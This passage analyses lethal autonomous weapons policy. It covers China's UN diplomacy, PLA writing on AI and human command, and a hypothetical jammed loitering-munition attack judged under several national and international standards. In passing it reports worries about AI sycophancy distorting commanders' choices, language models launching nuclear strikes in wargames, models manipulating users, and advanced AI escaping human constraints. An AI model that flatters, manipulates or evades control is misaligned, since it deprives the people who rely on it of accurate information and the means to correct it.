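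Putting definitions first lets any government hold up everything else, because under the consensus rule it can withhold agreement on the definition. China now makes this order explicit in its position on a treaty. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), it supports negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", but first wants consensus on "working characterisations" of LAWS and on the scope of regulation. A 2024 statement that Mako quotes has "when conditions are ripe", probably another translation of the same Chinese phrase.

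China already treated definitions as a precondition in 2016, so this is less of a retreat than it seems. But in the same 2016 paper it also supported developing a protocol, whereas now its support depends on states first agreeing on scope. It has set no deadline and has not explained how complete that agreement must be, so nobody can say when the condition will be met. In November 2025, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution calling for urgent work towards an instrument. According to the Lieber Institute, 156 states voted in favour and China abstained. Russia and the United States voted against.

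One of China's conditions has come closer to being met. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, provisionally characterises LAWS as weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. In its speech on that passage in September 2026, China asked for changes to the wording but did not bring back its five traits. It seems willing to accept a broad description of autonomous weapons, provided that the ban applies to a much smaller group. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) attributes the review conference's failure to agree on treaty negotiations that November to those two states and not to China.

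### Human-centered military AI

Since 2025 China has grouped its proposals under the name "human-centered military AI", or "a people-centered approach in military applications of AI". Both are probably translations of an expression built on *yi ren wei ben*, roughly "putting people first", which Chinese officials also use about many other policies. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025) presents five principles:

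- States should be prudent and responsible, and not use AI to seek absolute military advantage.
- A human is always "the final subject of responsibility", relevant weapons stay under human control, and military AI respects human dignity and human rights.
- "AI for Good" means that military AI should contribute to peace, comply with IHL and reduce collateral casualties.
- Under "agile governance", states assess risks early, train personnel and limit proliferation without hindering innovation.
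- States should make rules multilaterally, with the UN in its "due role".

Only the second principle is about the human role in using a weapon, and it adds nothing to the 2022 test. The reference to human rights separates China from Russia, which wants human rights law kept out of the discussion. The rest is mostly about relations between states, especially the worry that a country with a lead in AI will use it to dominate others. China's *Working paper* (2025), which it submitted to the parties to the convention that November, repeats the slogans about people and "AI for good" but does not discuss human control of weapons.

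The concept does not commit China to slowing its own programmes. Li Chijiang, a senior arms control official, explained it in February 2026 at a summit in Spain on responsible military AI, where China declined to sign the final declaration. Li said China would "advance military intelligentization" while refraining from an arms race, according to the ministry's account, which is reproduced in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

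China's Ministry of National Defense made a stricter statement the next month. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that the ministry's spokesperson, Jiang Bin, objected to giving algorithms the power to determine life and death. If China applied this objection to its own weapons, it would have to give up any that select and attack people by themselves, which the 2022 test permits. But Jiang was answering a question about American use of AI, so his remark is weak evidence of a new rule for the PLA.

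### Whether the ambiguity is deliberate

Kania attributes this to "strategic ambiguity", meaning that China keeps its position deliberately vague so it can support a ban in public and still build autonomous weapons. The call for a ban puts pressure on the United States and other democracies, whose armed forces are more sensitive to public opinion. Kania connects this with the PLA's idea of legal warfare, the use of law to constrain an opponent and deny it legitimacy. On the day in 2018 when China called for a ban on use, its air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

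The theory fits the events of 2018 well and explains why China would choose a ban on use and a list of traits that its own weapons could easily avoid. But the evidence about motive is indirect. Kania inferred it from the PLA's general approach to law and from the timing of two announcements, and in a large government such timing can be a coincidence. Kania also acknowledges that China has sometimes been willing to join arms control treaties that constrain it.

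Kania gives a reason to think China is at least partly sincere. The PLA has a centralised command culture that is reluctant to give even human subordinates much freedom, and as the armed wing of the Communist Party it must remain under political control. Its leaders would have little wish to release a weapon that nobody could stop. China can therefore sincerely support a ban on such weapons without giving up anything it wants.

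Since 2022, "ambiguity" has been a less accurate description of China's overall position. China has said openly that general prohibitions could undermine legitimate defence, that acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, and that each country should choose its own controls. It has not made clear whether four traits are enough for a ban, whether a jammed weapon still counts as one that people can suspend, or when conditions will be mature. China could resolve all three questions in a page, and its failure to do so is better evidence for Kania's theory than the events of 2018.

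## What Chinese military writers say about machines and commanders

China's diplomats say that people must keep control of weapons. Writers on command in the Chinese military press usually agree that a human should make the final decision, but many also expect machines to fight too fast for a person to take part in each attack. Some express both views in the same article. The two views are compatible if the commander chooses the plan and the machines carry it out, but that is much looser human control than approving every strike.

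### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese official theory divides the PLA's modernization into three steps, which Wang, Lathrop and colleagues explain in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Mechanization gives the army enough modern weapons. Informatization connects them and turns what their sensors detect into digital data. Intelligentization (*zhinenghua*) adds AI to manage that data, speed up decisions and automate weapons. For example, a mechanized air defence unit has missiles, an informatized one shares its radar picture with other units, and an intelligentized one has software that proposes or carries out the response.

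Xi Jinping called for faster intelligentization at the Communist Party's congress in October 2017. In 2020 he named the three steps together as the way to build a world-class military by the middle of the century. He used the word "intelligentization" three times at the 2022 congress, as Takagi (2025) notes in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*

Two PLA institutions have published textbooks called *Science of Military Strategy*, which give the strategic reasoning. Puranen and Kukkola cite the National Defense University's 2020 edition for the idea that China could "leap" from trailing to leading in military AI. They also quote a line from the Academy of Military Science's 2013 edition, adapted from Friedrich Engels, that warfare evolves "as a reflection of material reality". On this view, technology changes war whether or not anyone approves. An officer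 who believes this is more likely to ask where people will fit into war fought at machine speed than whether to allow such war.

These writings do not specify how much a weapon may do by itself. In *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, Bassler and Noon (2021) wrote that the PLA had not yet adopted a definition of intelligentization, let alone a formal plan. In *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, Metcalf (2022) found no public PLA policy on the ethics of military AI, and noted that PLA authors avoid making recommendations because policy is for the Party to decide. A researcher worried about accountability will instead summarise Western scholars who share that concern. Readers therefore have to guess whether a Chinese article about American robots is meant as a report, a warning or a proposal.

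### The argument from speed

Chinese authors often use an American model, the OODA loop, to describe combat. In this model, each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. The side that completes the loop faster forces the other to react. If software can complete most of the loop in seconds, a person who must approve each step becomes the slowest part.

In 2025 Gao and Chen, from an air defence brigade in China's Eastern Theater Command, described in *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, a targeting method that resembles how a taxi app assigns drivers. Headquarters issues a list of targets in real time, without deciding in advance which unit will strike which target. A "decision-support system" then compares the available weapons, estimates the damage each would do, assigns the strikes and coordinates the fire, "autonomously closing the kill chain" (the sequence of steps from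 finding a target to hitting it). The translation is by Wang and colleagues.

A person could still compile or approve the list of targets, but the passage mentions no human decision after the list goes out. The example also shows why decision support is hard to separate from autonomous weapons. Software that only recommends which battery should fire is decision support. If the battery fires on the software's assignment without anyone checking, the whole network works like one large autonomous weapon, even though each missile is ordinary.

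Other authors expect people to withdraw in stages. Takagi read all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023, and 132 of them dealt with military AI. Some of the authors foresee three phases in command:

1. AI improves the commander's own decisions, for instance by finding similar battles in the history of war.
2. AI drafts reconnaissance plans, firing plans and eventually whole operational plans from the commander's guidance.
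3. AI takes part from planning through to combat and dominates decisions on the battlefield.

The evidence for the third phase is thin. One argument was that AI already outscored most people on the American bar exam and so might come to surpass most commanders. Another was that AI might learn to predict wars without human experience, because AlphaZero, a game-playing program, had beaten its predecessor without studying any human games. The objection from the Russian debate, that war is much harder to simulate than a game, applies here too. One *PLA Daily* author objected that learning fast enough to keep up with a battle would take computing power that only quantum computers could supply.

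*The China AI and Autonomy Report* describes a Chinese article in which keeping a human in the loop is only an intermediate stage in the command of autonomous weapons. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, found a less drastic forecast, in which officers and AI normally make decisions together and make up for each other's weaknesses. Puranen and Kukkola report the related idea of "hybrid intelligence", in which the commander sets broad objectives, the system offers several plans, and the commander chooses one and develops it. In the longer term, Chinese authors expect people to design and manage machine formations from the rear. People in that role exercise control mostly before the fighting starts.

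The argument from speed is strongest for missile defence and electronic warfare, where people are already too slow. It is weaker for a drone that searches a district for trucks over several hours, since an operator would often have time to look at the picture. Jamming may still cut the operator off, but that problem has different solutions. Evidence for the argument is also limited. For January 2024 to July 2025, Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up the OODA loop, and no publicised results.

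### Why the commander keeps the decision

*PLA Daily* also regularly assures readers that a person will decide. For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 articles that the newspaper published from January 2018 to June 2026. The number of articles explicitly stating that a human commander makes the final decision, or is responsible for it, rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

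Much of that increase reflects growth in writing about AI, from 967 articles to 2,513 over the same period. As a share of this coverage, the assurances rose from about 5 percent to 6 percent, so enthusiasm for AI has not led the newspaper to neglect the commander's role. The newspaper belongs to the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, and Lim treats its articles as evidence of the institution's authorised position, not of what officers privately think.

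Chinese military writers usually justify keeping humans in command on grounds of responsibility. According to one 2025 article that Lim cites, AI cannot settle who holds authority and responsibility in command, because only a human commander can bear the risks of war. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College wrote in 2024 that because AI models cannot take responsibility, users must understand the models' limits and set clear rules on accountability. Bu gave skill as another reason in *PLA Daily* in 2025, comparing AI to a violin, which is only as good as its player.

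Responsibility is a more durable reason than the one many Russian officers give, that software cannot yet match a commander's experience. Better software would weaken the Russian argument, but it would not make a machine answerable to a court. Some Chinese writers also argue from the limits of software. Takagi found the view that AI can approach human intelligence but not surpass it "until the technological singularity arrives", which makes the case for a human commander depend on a forecast.

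Neither argument establishes when the commander has to decide. Lim notes that *PLA Daily* describes humans in, on and out of the loop, with commanders delegating limited autonomy and keeping the power to intervene. An article can therefore affirm the commander's final authority and still accept that weapons choose their own targets within an approved plan. Lim's keyword count does not distinguish such an article from one promising that a person will approve each strike.

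In March 2021, *PLA Daily* printed a debate about unmanned weapons. Liang argued that unmanned systems would eventually do nearly all the fighting, with very few human casualties. Hong replied that people must control the "right to fire". Hong pointed to civilians killed by American drones and argued that fighting from a distance weakens moral restraint. But people operated those drones, so the example shows that human control over firing does not prevent such deaths. The newspaper left the question open, and Metcalf infers that the PLA, and by extension the Party, had not decided.

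### The Party's control of the army

Metcalf argues that the main obstacle to autonomous weapons in China is the PLA's first principle, obedience to the Communist Party. An operator has to hand control to the software at some point, and Metcalf writes that current PLA doctrine does not accept this. The PLA would have to find a way to use autonomous systems while keeping the Party in absolute control.

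This is largely an inference. Metcalf acknowledges that none of the PLA sources on AI ethics he examined discussed the Party's interests. Lim found that *PLA Daily* defends human command in operational terms more than 20 times as often as in terms of Party control. However, *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson 2026) lists "the primacy of Party-led human control" among three defining principles of the Chinese debate. It draws on official and academic sources as well as military ones, which may account for some of the difference. Military writers may also take the Party's authority for granted. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why they found no PLA articles about making AI "politically reliable", even though other parts of the Chinese government regulate the content AI may produce.

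The Red Cross wants a person to judge whether a particular attack is lawful, while the Party wants its forces to do what the leadership orders and nothing else. A machine might serve the Party's aim better than an officer, because a drone swarm does not refuse an order or join a coup. If the leadership trusted its software more than its officers, the same political motive could lead it to remove people from the decision.

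There are some signs of such distrust. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. By August the seven-seat commission had only two members, Xi and a career discipline inspector. Lim discusses a March 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article in which Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, drawing on thousands of Chinese procurement requests, suggest that the leadership may look to AI decision support to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. The PLA's own phrase for this weakness is the "five incapables", which include officers' inability to judge a situation or make operational decisions independently.

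Lim found almost no support in *PLA Daily* for replacing commanders in this way and doubts that it would work. Officers who have seen their superiors purged may exaggerate their units' readiness, and command software that uses their reports will then rely on false information. A purge could therefore make this software less reliable while hardly affecting target recognition, which uses cameras and radar. Many articles discuss the quality of data for AI, but Lim found none that linked it to the purges, perhaps because no author could publish such a claim.

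### Doubts about trusting the software

Chinese experts are less confident about AI than the forecasts of machine-run war suggest. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study of Chinese writing by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, reports that many of the experts it covers have misgivings about using AI that isn't trustworthy enough in military settings. They also seem worried that the PLA's standards, testing and evaluation are not robust enough. Without good software testing, an army cannot know whether a weapon is reliable, and reliability is one of China's own conditions for an acceptable autonomous weapon.

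Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles from PLA-affiliated journals and found more specific worries: real data are scarce, especially for underwater operations and complex air combat; an enemy can feed the software false signals, maps and videos; and AI may make mistakes so unlike human ones that its users fail to notice them. Zeng and Li, whom they cite, expect AI to "change the nature of the fog of war" rather than remove it.

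Several of these faults would undermine a person's decision without taking it away from them. *PLA Daily* warned of "AI sycophancy", a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear (Liu, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*). If a commander already favours an attack from the north, a sycophantic model might overstate its chances and leave out the alternatives, and the commander might then approve it. The commander would still have made the final decision, as doctrine requires, but on distorted information. Chinese authors propose training officers better and presenting options more clearly, which would help only if officers also had time to question what they saw.

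The studies differ on how much PLA authors worry about escalation and loss of control. Wang and colleagues found little attention to either. Takagi found *PLA Daily* articles from 2023 about unmanned weapons acting against their operators' commands and about operations moving too fast for political leaders. Lawfare also reports that Chinese experts fear delegating decisions to machines could cause a conflict to escalate. The difference probably comes from the samples, since many of the journal articles that Wang and colleagues read concern engineering problems such as radar recognition and swarm formation, and their authors had little reason to discuss crises.

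According to Metcalf's summary of their 2019 article, Cai and colleagues at the PLA's Academy of Military Science asked how to set rules for unmanned vehicles when "the power of choice is decided by the algorithm", and who would answer for a weapon that destroyed a civilian target by mistake. They also raised the possibility that a superintelligence could one day enslave humanity.

### Two meanings of losing control

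That last fear has since appeared in the Party's most authoritative publications. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, published in 2026 in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warns that the most advanced AI models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could endanger humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), knew of no stronger language on existential risk in an outlet of that standing.

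"Control" in the *Qiushi* essay means that an AI system stays within the limits its makers set. In the Geneva talks it means that a person decides, or at least constrains, how a weapon uses force. A weapon can meet either condition without the other. A loitering munition with a fixed recognition program stays within its makers' limits, but it may strike a target that no person has chosen. Conversely, an officer might approve every strike on the advice of a model that has learned to manipulate its users. The essay is evidence that the Party takes runaway AI seriously, but it does not show that the PLA will keep an operator in charge of each attack.

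Rong and Hu (2025), of the National Defense University, discussed both kinds of control in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, published in *PLA Daily* in January 2025. They asked how artificial general intelligence, AI at roughly the human level, would affect war. Hu has held the rank of major general and designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system.

Rong and Hu describe a dilemma over the use of force. If people keep the authority to fire, AGI loses much of its value as a deterrent, presumably because an enemy can count on human hesitation. If AGI receives that authority, machines decide who lives and dies. Rong and Hu mention wargaming research in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks, even from a neutral posture. They also ask whether people could supervise a system more intelligent than themselves.

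The article concludes that AI must remain under human control and "aligned" to human values, but it does not say whether this requires a person in the loop for each attack. It also urges readers to embrace AGI "boldly". The article seems to have had little public follow-up in the PLA, where discussion moved on to practical matters such as procurement and the use of the Chinese model DeepSeek.

The two kinds of control overlap most for weapons that keep learning in use. China lists five traits of an unacceptable weapon, and one of them, expanding its functions beyond human expectations, is close to what the *Qiushi* essay describes. China could therefore use the essay to support its proposed ban, but the essay gives no reason to restrict a weapon that follows orders but picks its own targets.

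### Where the writing fits China's diplomacy and where it strains it

The emphasis on the responsible commander fits China's position at the UN, where it tells other governments that a human always bears final responsibility. *PLA Daily* tells officers much the same. The doubts about data and testing support China's call for restraint over immature technology. Even a supervised swarm could meet China's standard for an acceptable weapon, as long as people can suspend it at any time.

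That condition is hard to reconcile with the argument from speed. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019) predicts an era of "flash wars", in which autonomous fighting between machines "might be the only way out". It also calls human soldiers the "ultimate decision makers" and says the biggest challenge for human-machine technology is ensuring that they can take over at any time. In a fight that lasts seconds, a person with the authority to suspend a weapon may not have time to do so. If China means its condition literally, the PLA would have to keep its weapons out of such fights or slow them down, and the theorists who argue from speed propose neither.

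China's promise not to seek "absolute military advantage" also fits poorly with what officers write. Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, wrote in 2025 of creating "a new generational gap" with the armed forces of developed countries. According to a summary by Chinascope, a January 2026 article on the *People's Daily* website called for redesigning command for greater speed and turning technological advantages into battlefield dominance. Such ambitions would hardly reassure a rival, though they are ordinary for a military and the word "absolute" leaves China some room to pursue them.

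PLA authors also judge the same prediction differently depending on whose weapons they have in mind. Researchers at Fu's university warned in 2024 that autonomous weapons would make it easier for a "hegemonic country", evidently the United States, to intervene abroad. Chinese diplomats use this warning too. Pang Hongliang of the National Defense University had similarly predicted in 2018 that such weapons would make using force politically easier. But Pang also thought that robots might fight great-power wars at sea or in deserts with fewer human deaths, which gives the PLA a reason to want the weapons.

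Qiao-Franco and Bode attribute such inconsistencies to competing practices in the economy, science and technology, defence, and diplomacy. They interviewed Chinese delegates and examined what Chinese actors do in each area, and found that these practices produce different ideas of proper human control and pull China's position in different directions. On their account, one government can hold several views, with "many shades of grey" between human control and machine autonomy. For example, a company might want a definition that spares its civilian drones, an air force faster weapons, and a diplomat a ban that other countries will welcome.

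This account competes with Kania's theory of deliberate ambiguity. If Qiao-Franco and Bode are right, the diplomats who called for a ban in 2018 and the air force officers who announced a swarm contest the same day may each have been doing their own jobs. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, writing in 2026, still consider the ambiguity strategic. Both explanations can be partly true, because a government may notice an accidental contradiction, find it useful and leave it alone. But deliberate ambiguity should last as long as it serves China, whereas a position that emerges from competing practices could change if one of those practices changed, for instance if the PLA came to depend on weapons that nobody can suspend.

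## Where the standards of control differ: one attack judged by each

The lists of safeguards overlap, so the differences between the standards are easier to see in a single hypothetical attack.

A commander launches twenty loitering munitions to search a 10 km by 10 km square for armoured vehicles. Each carries one warhead and a fixed recognition program, and dives on the first vehicle that fits its target profile. Operators can watch the video and call off any attack. After five minutes the enemy jams the link. The munitions keep searching for another 35 minutes, and then a timer disarms any that have found nothing.

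The square covers 100 square kilometres, or five for each munition. A vehicle travelling at 60 km an hour can cross it in ten minutes, so an armoured ambulance that was far outside the square at launch could be inside it soon after the link fails. IHL protects the ambulance, but from the air it may look much like a troop carrier. In this example, the commander had good information, found no armoured ambulances nearby and reasonably judged that the attack would be lawful.

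### Four standards that would probably allow it

Russia would allow the attack. Its definition of LAWS excludes ordnance, so the munitions probably don't count as LAWS, but in 2025 Russia applied its eight methods of control to every weapon with AI. Jamming prevents only one of them, timely intervention and deactivation, and Russia does not require a state to use every method. The commander has limited the targets, the time, the area and the number of munitions, and good components, testing, training and factory checks don't depend on a radio link.

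The United States would allow the attack if the right officials had approved the weapon. The Pentagon would probably class the munitions as autonomous, because it is hard to describe any armour in 100 square kilometres as a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. They would then need the two senior approvals or a waiver. The commander exercises the required judgment at launch.

Losing the link would not change this. According to a United Nations transcript, the American delegation told the expert group on 1 September 2026 that the law always requires a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and measures that limit civilian harm. It treated the power to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement as required only "to the extent feasible", and jamming makes it unfeasible. The attack fits less well with the demand for controllable AI in President Trump's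 June 2026 memorandum, because nobody can monitor or correct the munitions once the link is gone. It is unclear how strictly the Pentagon would apply that demand to a weapon in flight.

The two-tier approach is still only a proposal. Its most developed version is the rolling text of the GGE on LAWS. The December 2025 draft prohibits the use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires. The commander can argue that a 40-minute search for armour meets this standard, provided that few protected vehicles use the roads. The draft also recommends a chain of command, limits on the operation and a way to stop the weapon. It calls for weapons that "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate self-destruct" or similar mechanisms. Because of the "and/or", the timer alone satisfies this measure, and the attack would fail it without one.

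Failing the draft's standard would have limited consequences, because the draft says only that states "should" take these measures. Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) that the text calls for human control without making clear that a weapon lacking it is prohibited.

The ICRC would probably accept the attack too. Tanks are military objectives by nature, the only kind of target it would permit. Its delegate told the expert group in September 2026 that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily the weapon directly. The delegate also said that the draft's measures, including the ability to deactivate the weapon, are a minimum for every autonomous weapon. A timer set before launch arguably meets the deactivation requirement. The ICRC would be more likely to object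 to the size of the area, because the commander must foresee the possible strikes across all of it, and to a target profile too crude to exclude ambulances.

### The gap between China's categories

The attack clearly fails only China's test. In its 2022 paper, China wrote that people can suspend an acceptable weapon "at any time". After five minutes nobody can suspend these munitions, so they are not acceptable. But they also lack most of the five traits of an unacceptable weapon:

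- **Lethality:** present, since they carry warheads.
- **Autonomy:** absent, because China requires that no human can intervene during "the entire process", and operators could do so for five minutes.
- **Impossibility for termination:** doubtful. Operators could stop the munitions at first, and the timer stops them at the end.
- **Indiscriminate killing:** absent, because they look for armoured vehicles.
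- **Evolution:** absent, because the recognition program is fixed.

The munitions certainly have one of the five traits and perhaps a second, but China has proposed a treaty only for weapons with all five. Under China's paper, they are neither acceptable nor banned, and no rule covers them.

A lethal weapon that nobody can stop may have or lack each of the other three traits, which gives eight possible combinations. China's ban covers one of them and leaves the other seven in this gap.

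People must be able to stop a weapon in China's acceptable category at any time, while a weapon in its unacceptable category is impossible to stop from the start. A weapon that people can stop for five minutes out of 40 fits neither category, so China could not close this gap just by banning every lethal weapon that nobody can stop.

China could reply that it classifies weapons, not missions. These munitions have a shutdown command, and an enemy's jammer does not change their design. The 2022 paper's allowance for battlefield conditions would support this argument. But "at any time" would then mean little in war, when jamming is most likely.

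In September 2026 the Chinese delegate observed that some small autonomous weapons deactivate automatically when they lose their connection, which suggests a better solution. Munitions built this way would have disarmed themselves after five minutes, though strictly a machine, not a person, would have suspended them. But China was arguing for a looser rule, under which designers would include deactivation and self-destruction capabilities "as needed", so a state could decide that its munitions needed neither.

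At the same meeting, China supported a sentence saying that human control need not be constant. This is compatible with the 2022 test because people who are not constantly controlling a weapon can still have the power to suspend it, whereas jamming takes that power away.

### Changing one fact at a time

Each of the last three columns below changes only one fact of the original case. All the verdicts assume that the attack complies with existing law.

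| Standard | Link cut after five minutes | Link keeps working | Targets are people | Software learns in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's methods | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| China's categories | Neither acceptable nor banned | Acceptable | Neither | Neither |
| US standard | Permitted if approved | Permitted if approved | Permitted if approved | Approval doubtful |
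| December 2025 draft | Permitted because of the timer | Permitted | Fails a recommended limit | Fails a recommended limit; perhaps prohibited |
| Red Cross | Probably permitted | Probably permitted | Prohibited | Prohibited if unpredictable |

A working link changes the verdict only under China's standard, but it gives the commander more to do under every standard. Operators who see an ambulance can now call off the attack, as IHL requires. But an operator watching twenty video feeds may not notice it, and may do little more than let the attacks proceed. For this reason, Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) supported a draft that counted weapons needing "only nominal human input after activation" as autonomous. China's test is whether people *can* suspend the weapon, so it does not exclude a weapon whose operator is too busy to do so.

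If the munitions target soldiers, the Red Cross would prohibit them with or without a link. The December 2025 draft asked states to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects", which seems to rule out targeting people, but the July 2026 draft dropped this limit. Russia, China and the United States propose no separate rule for human targets, so they would judge each weapon or attack under existing law. A munition that cannot recognise surrender would rarely comply with that law.

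Suppose instead that the weapon's software learns that tanks often stand under camouflage nets and starts to attack anything under a net, including a farmer's lorry. Under the December 2025 draft, a weapon should not significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". If the commander could not foresee the change, the draft's prohibition might also apply, and the Red Cross's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would. The Pentagon would struggle to show in testing that such a weapon stays within the commander's intent.

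Under China's scheme, the munitions would gain the trait of evolution but still lack at least two others, so their status would stay the same even though they would be worse by China's own criteria. Russia's eight methods do not mention learning.

The American delegation called the Geneva rule on modifications "problematic from both a practical and legal perspective". Israel raised a similar objection, arguing that software may lawfully update itself within limits that people set beforehand. That argument is fair for a munition that learns to ignore inflatable decoys, but much less convincing for one that adds new kinds of target.

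### *Kontrol'*, *upravlenie* and *kekong*

Some of the verdicts depend on which word "control" translates. After five minutes the commander has lost *upravlenie*, the power to steer the munitions. Whether the commander has also lost *kontrol'* (checking) is less clear. Nobody can observe the munitions any more, but inspectors checked them at the factory and officers checked their settings before launch. A Russian drafter can therefore point to several kinds of *kontrol'* over a weapon that an English reader would consider out of control.

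The official English versions of Russia's papers show signs of this problem. The 2024 paper lists admitting trained people to "management (control)" of the weapons, while the June 2026 paper has "operation of relevant systems (control)" in the same place. The brackets suggest that the Russian original uses both words.

China's 2022 paper says that acceptable weapons are "manageable". This probably translates *kekong* (controllable), which Chinese official texts on AI often list beside "secure" and "reliable", but the UN issued no Chinese text to check it against. *Kekong* describes a property of the weapon, whereas *kongzhi* is the usual word for control itself. A jammed munition might still be *kekong* in the sense that its makers gave it a shutdown command, which would help China argue that its categories apply to designs and not missions. But the paper also says that acceptable weapons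 are "always under human control", which is harder to claim for a munition that no longer receives commands.

The usual Chinese words for "suspend" and "terminate" can also be confused. They are both pronounced *zhongzhi* and differ only in their first character, so an interpreter has to tell them apart from the context. The difference matters here because the timer will terminate the search but nobody can suspend it.

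### Before launch or until the strike

The standards differ most on when a person must exercise control. Israel told the expert group that people can exercise judgement through design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon. Russia wrote in 2025 that control is "based on all information available at the moment this decision is made", meaning the decision to use force. If that decision is made at launch, an ambulance arriving 20 minutes later does not show that the commander lacked control under Russia's standard.

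Norway disagreed. It accepted that a judgement made before activation is sometimes enough, but said that IHL's duty of constant care requires people to reassess as circumstances change. When the law calls for a new judgement, they must be able to apply it to the weapon. By this standard, the attack is acceptable as long as nothing important changes in the square. Once ambulances start to arrive, the commander needs to apply a new judgement to the weapon but no longer has a link to it.

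Pakistan distinguished between care, which is a standard of conduct, and capacity, which is the ability to act. The commander in this case may have taken all the care that could be expected and still have had no capacity to act after five minutes. Pakistan objected that a standard based only on care is met "whatever the system was capable of doing".

A limit on the number of engagements could preserve some human control without a link. Norway favours requiring new authorisation after a certain number of strikes. If the limit were five, the other fifteen munitions would have to wait for an approval that could not reach them. The munitions would also have to count each other's strikes, which jamming might disrupt too. The commander could instead release five at a time. The ICRC and Nigeria also wanted this limit back in the draft, while Denmark welcomed its deletion.

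### Direct control and supervision by machines

Few governments insist that control must be direct. Canada, Bulgaria and Denmark all told the expert group that it need not be, at least not constantly. Sri Lanka was an exception, warning that the word "indirect" creates a loophole that could let machines attack without real-time supervision. Singapore gave the best practical argument for allowing indirect control, which is that threats in air defence arrive within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene meaningfully. This argument does not cover the twenty munitions, which search for 40 minutes. Jamming prevents their operators from intervening, and an army can respond to jamming by ending the search.

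States disagree more about whether a machine may do the supervising, and they don't divide into the usual blocs. Russia would accept intervention by an "upper-level control system" in place of a human operator. Finland, which supports the two-tier approach, made a related argument in September 2026. It said that every weapon has a point after which people cannot abort the attack, but that an autonomous weapon's "onboard intelligence" still can. For instance, a munition might detect a red cross on a vehicle's roof and pull away.

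Finland described a machine that can only abort attacks, which makes it safer than Russia's upper-level system. But an onboard safeguard often relies on the same camera and recognition software as the attack. If the software has misidentified the ambulance as a troop carrier, that result won't trigger an abort.

The dispute also affected the word order in the group's text. Pakistan objected to changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment", because "control" without "human" in front of it could suggest that a machine could control itself. Britain supported the change and said that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that may be needed. The transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* indicates that the final report, which the group adopted on 4 September 2026, uses the new order.

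### Who sets the minimum

Russia leaves the choice of control methods to each state, a position it repeated at a preparatory meeting for the review conference a week after the report's adoption. China took a similar position in the expert group, where its delegate called legal obligations "internal affairs" and said there could be no uniform standard for them. China also found the draft's limits on scale, duration and area too restrictive and asked to keep only the limit on types of target. Russia, by contrast, includes limits on time and area among its possible methods. Under China's wording, the commander's 40-minute limit and 10 km square would not even be recommended.

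The United States accepts a minimum, because its three measures apply to every attack. But it ties them to what existing law requires, and how much assessment a commander must do depends on the time available. Canada and Australia treat the measures on the draft's longer list as dependent on the circumstances. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated that the report's references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard.

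The ICRC, Bangladesh and Belgium want compulsory measures. Sri Lanka warned that if the measures depended on context, an army could cite the operational situation to lower the level of control in the middle of a war. But the ICRC acknowledges that the draft sets no maximum area or time, so even if every measure became compulsory, each army would still decide for itself whether 100 square kilometres for 40 minutes is too much. It would no longer be allowed to launch the munitions without any means of stopping them, though, so in this case it would have to keep the timer.

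## Who is responsible for an unlawful strike: Russian, Chinese and Western legal arguments

Suppose the enemy jams the link and, 20 minutes later, one of the twenty munitions hits an armoured ambulance and kills the crew. The commander had good information at launch and could not call the weapon off. Russia, China and the Western governments all hold that humans must answer for such a strike. But answering for it could mean that a government pays compensation, an officer loses a command or a court imprisons someone, and each has different legal conditions.

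### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for harm caused by learning machines, whose behaviour neither the maker nor the user can fully predict. Weapons that do not learn can also create this gap. A machine cannot be guilty of a crime, because it has no intentions and prison would not punish it. A person is usually guilty only if they had the state of mind that the crime requires. If the commander neither wanted nor expected the strike, it can kill an ambulance crew without anyone having committed a crime.

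State responsibility depends less on anyone's state of mind than other forms of legal responsibility do. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything its armed forces do and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. No court has to convict a soldier first. But there must be a violation, and a state can argue that it hit an ambulance by accident in a lawful attack. Victims' families will also struggle to find a court that can hear a claim against a foreign army.

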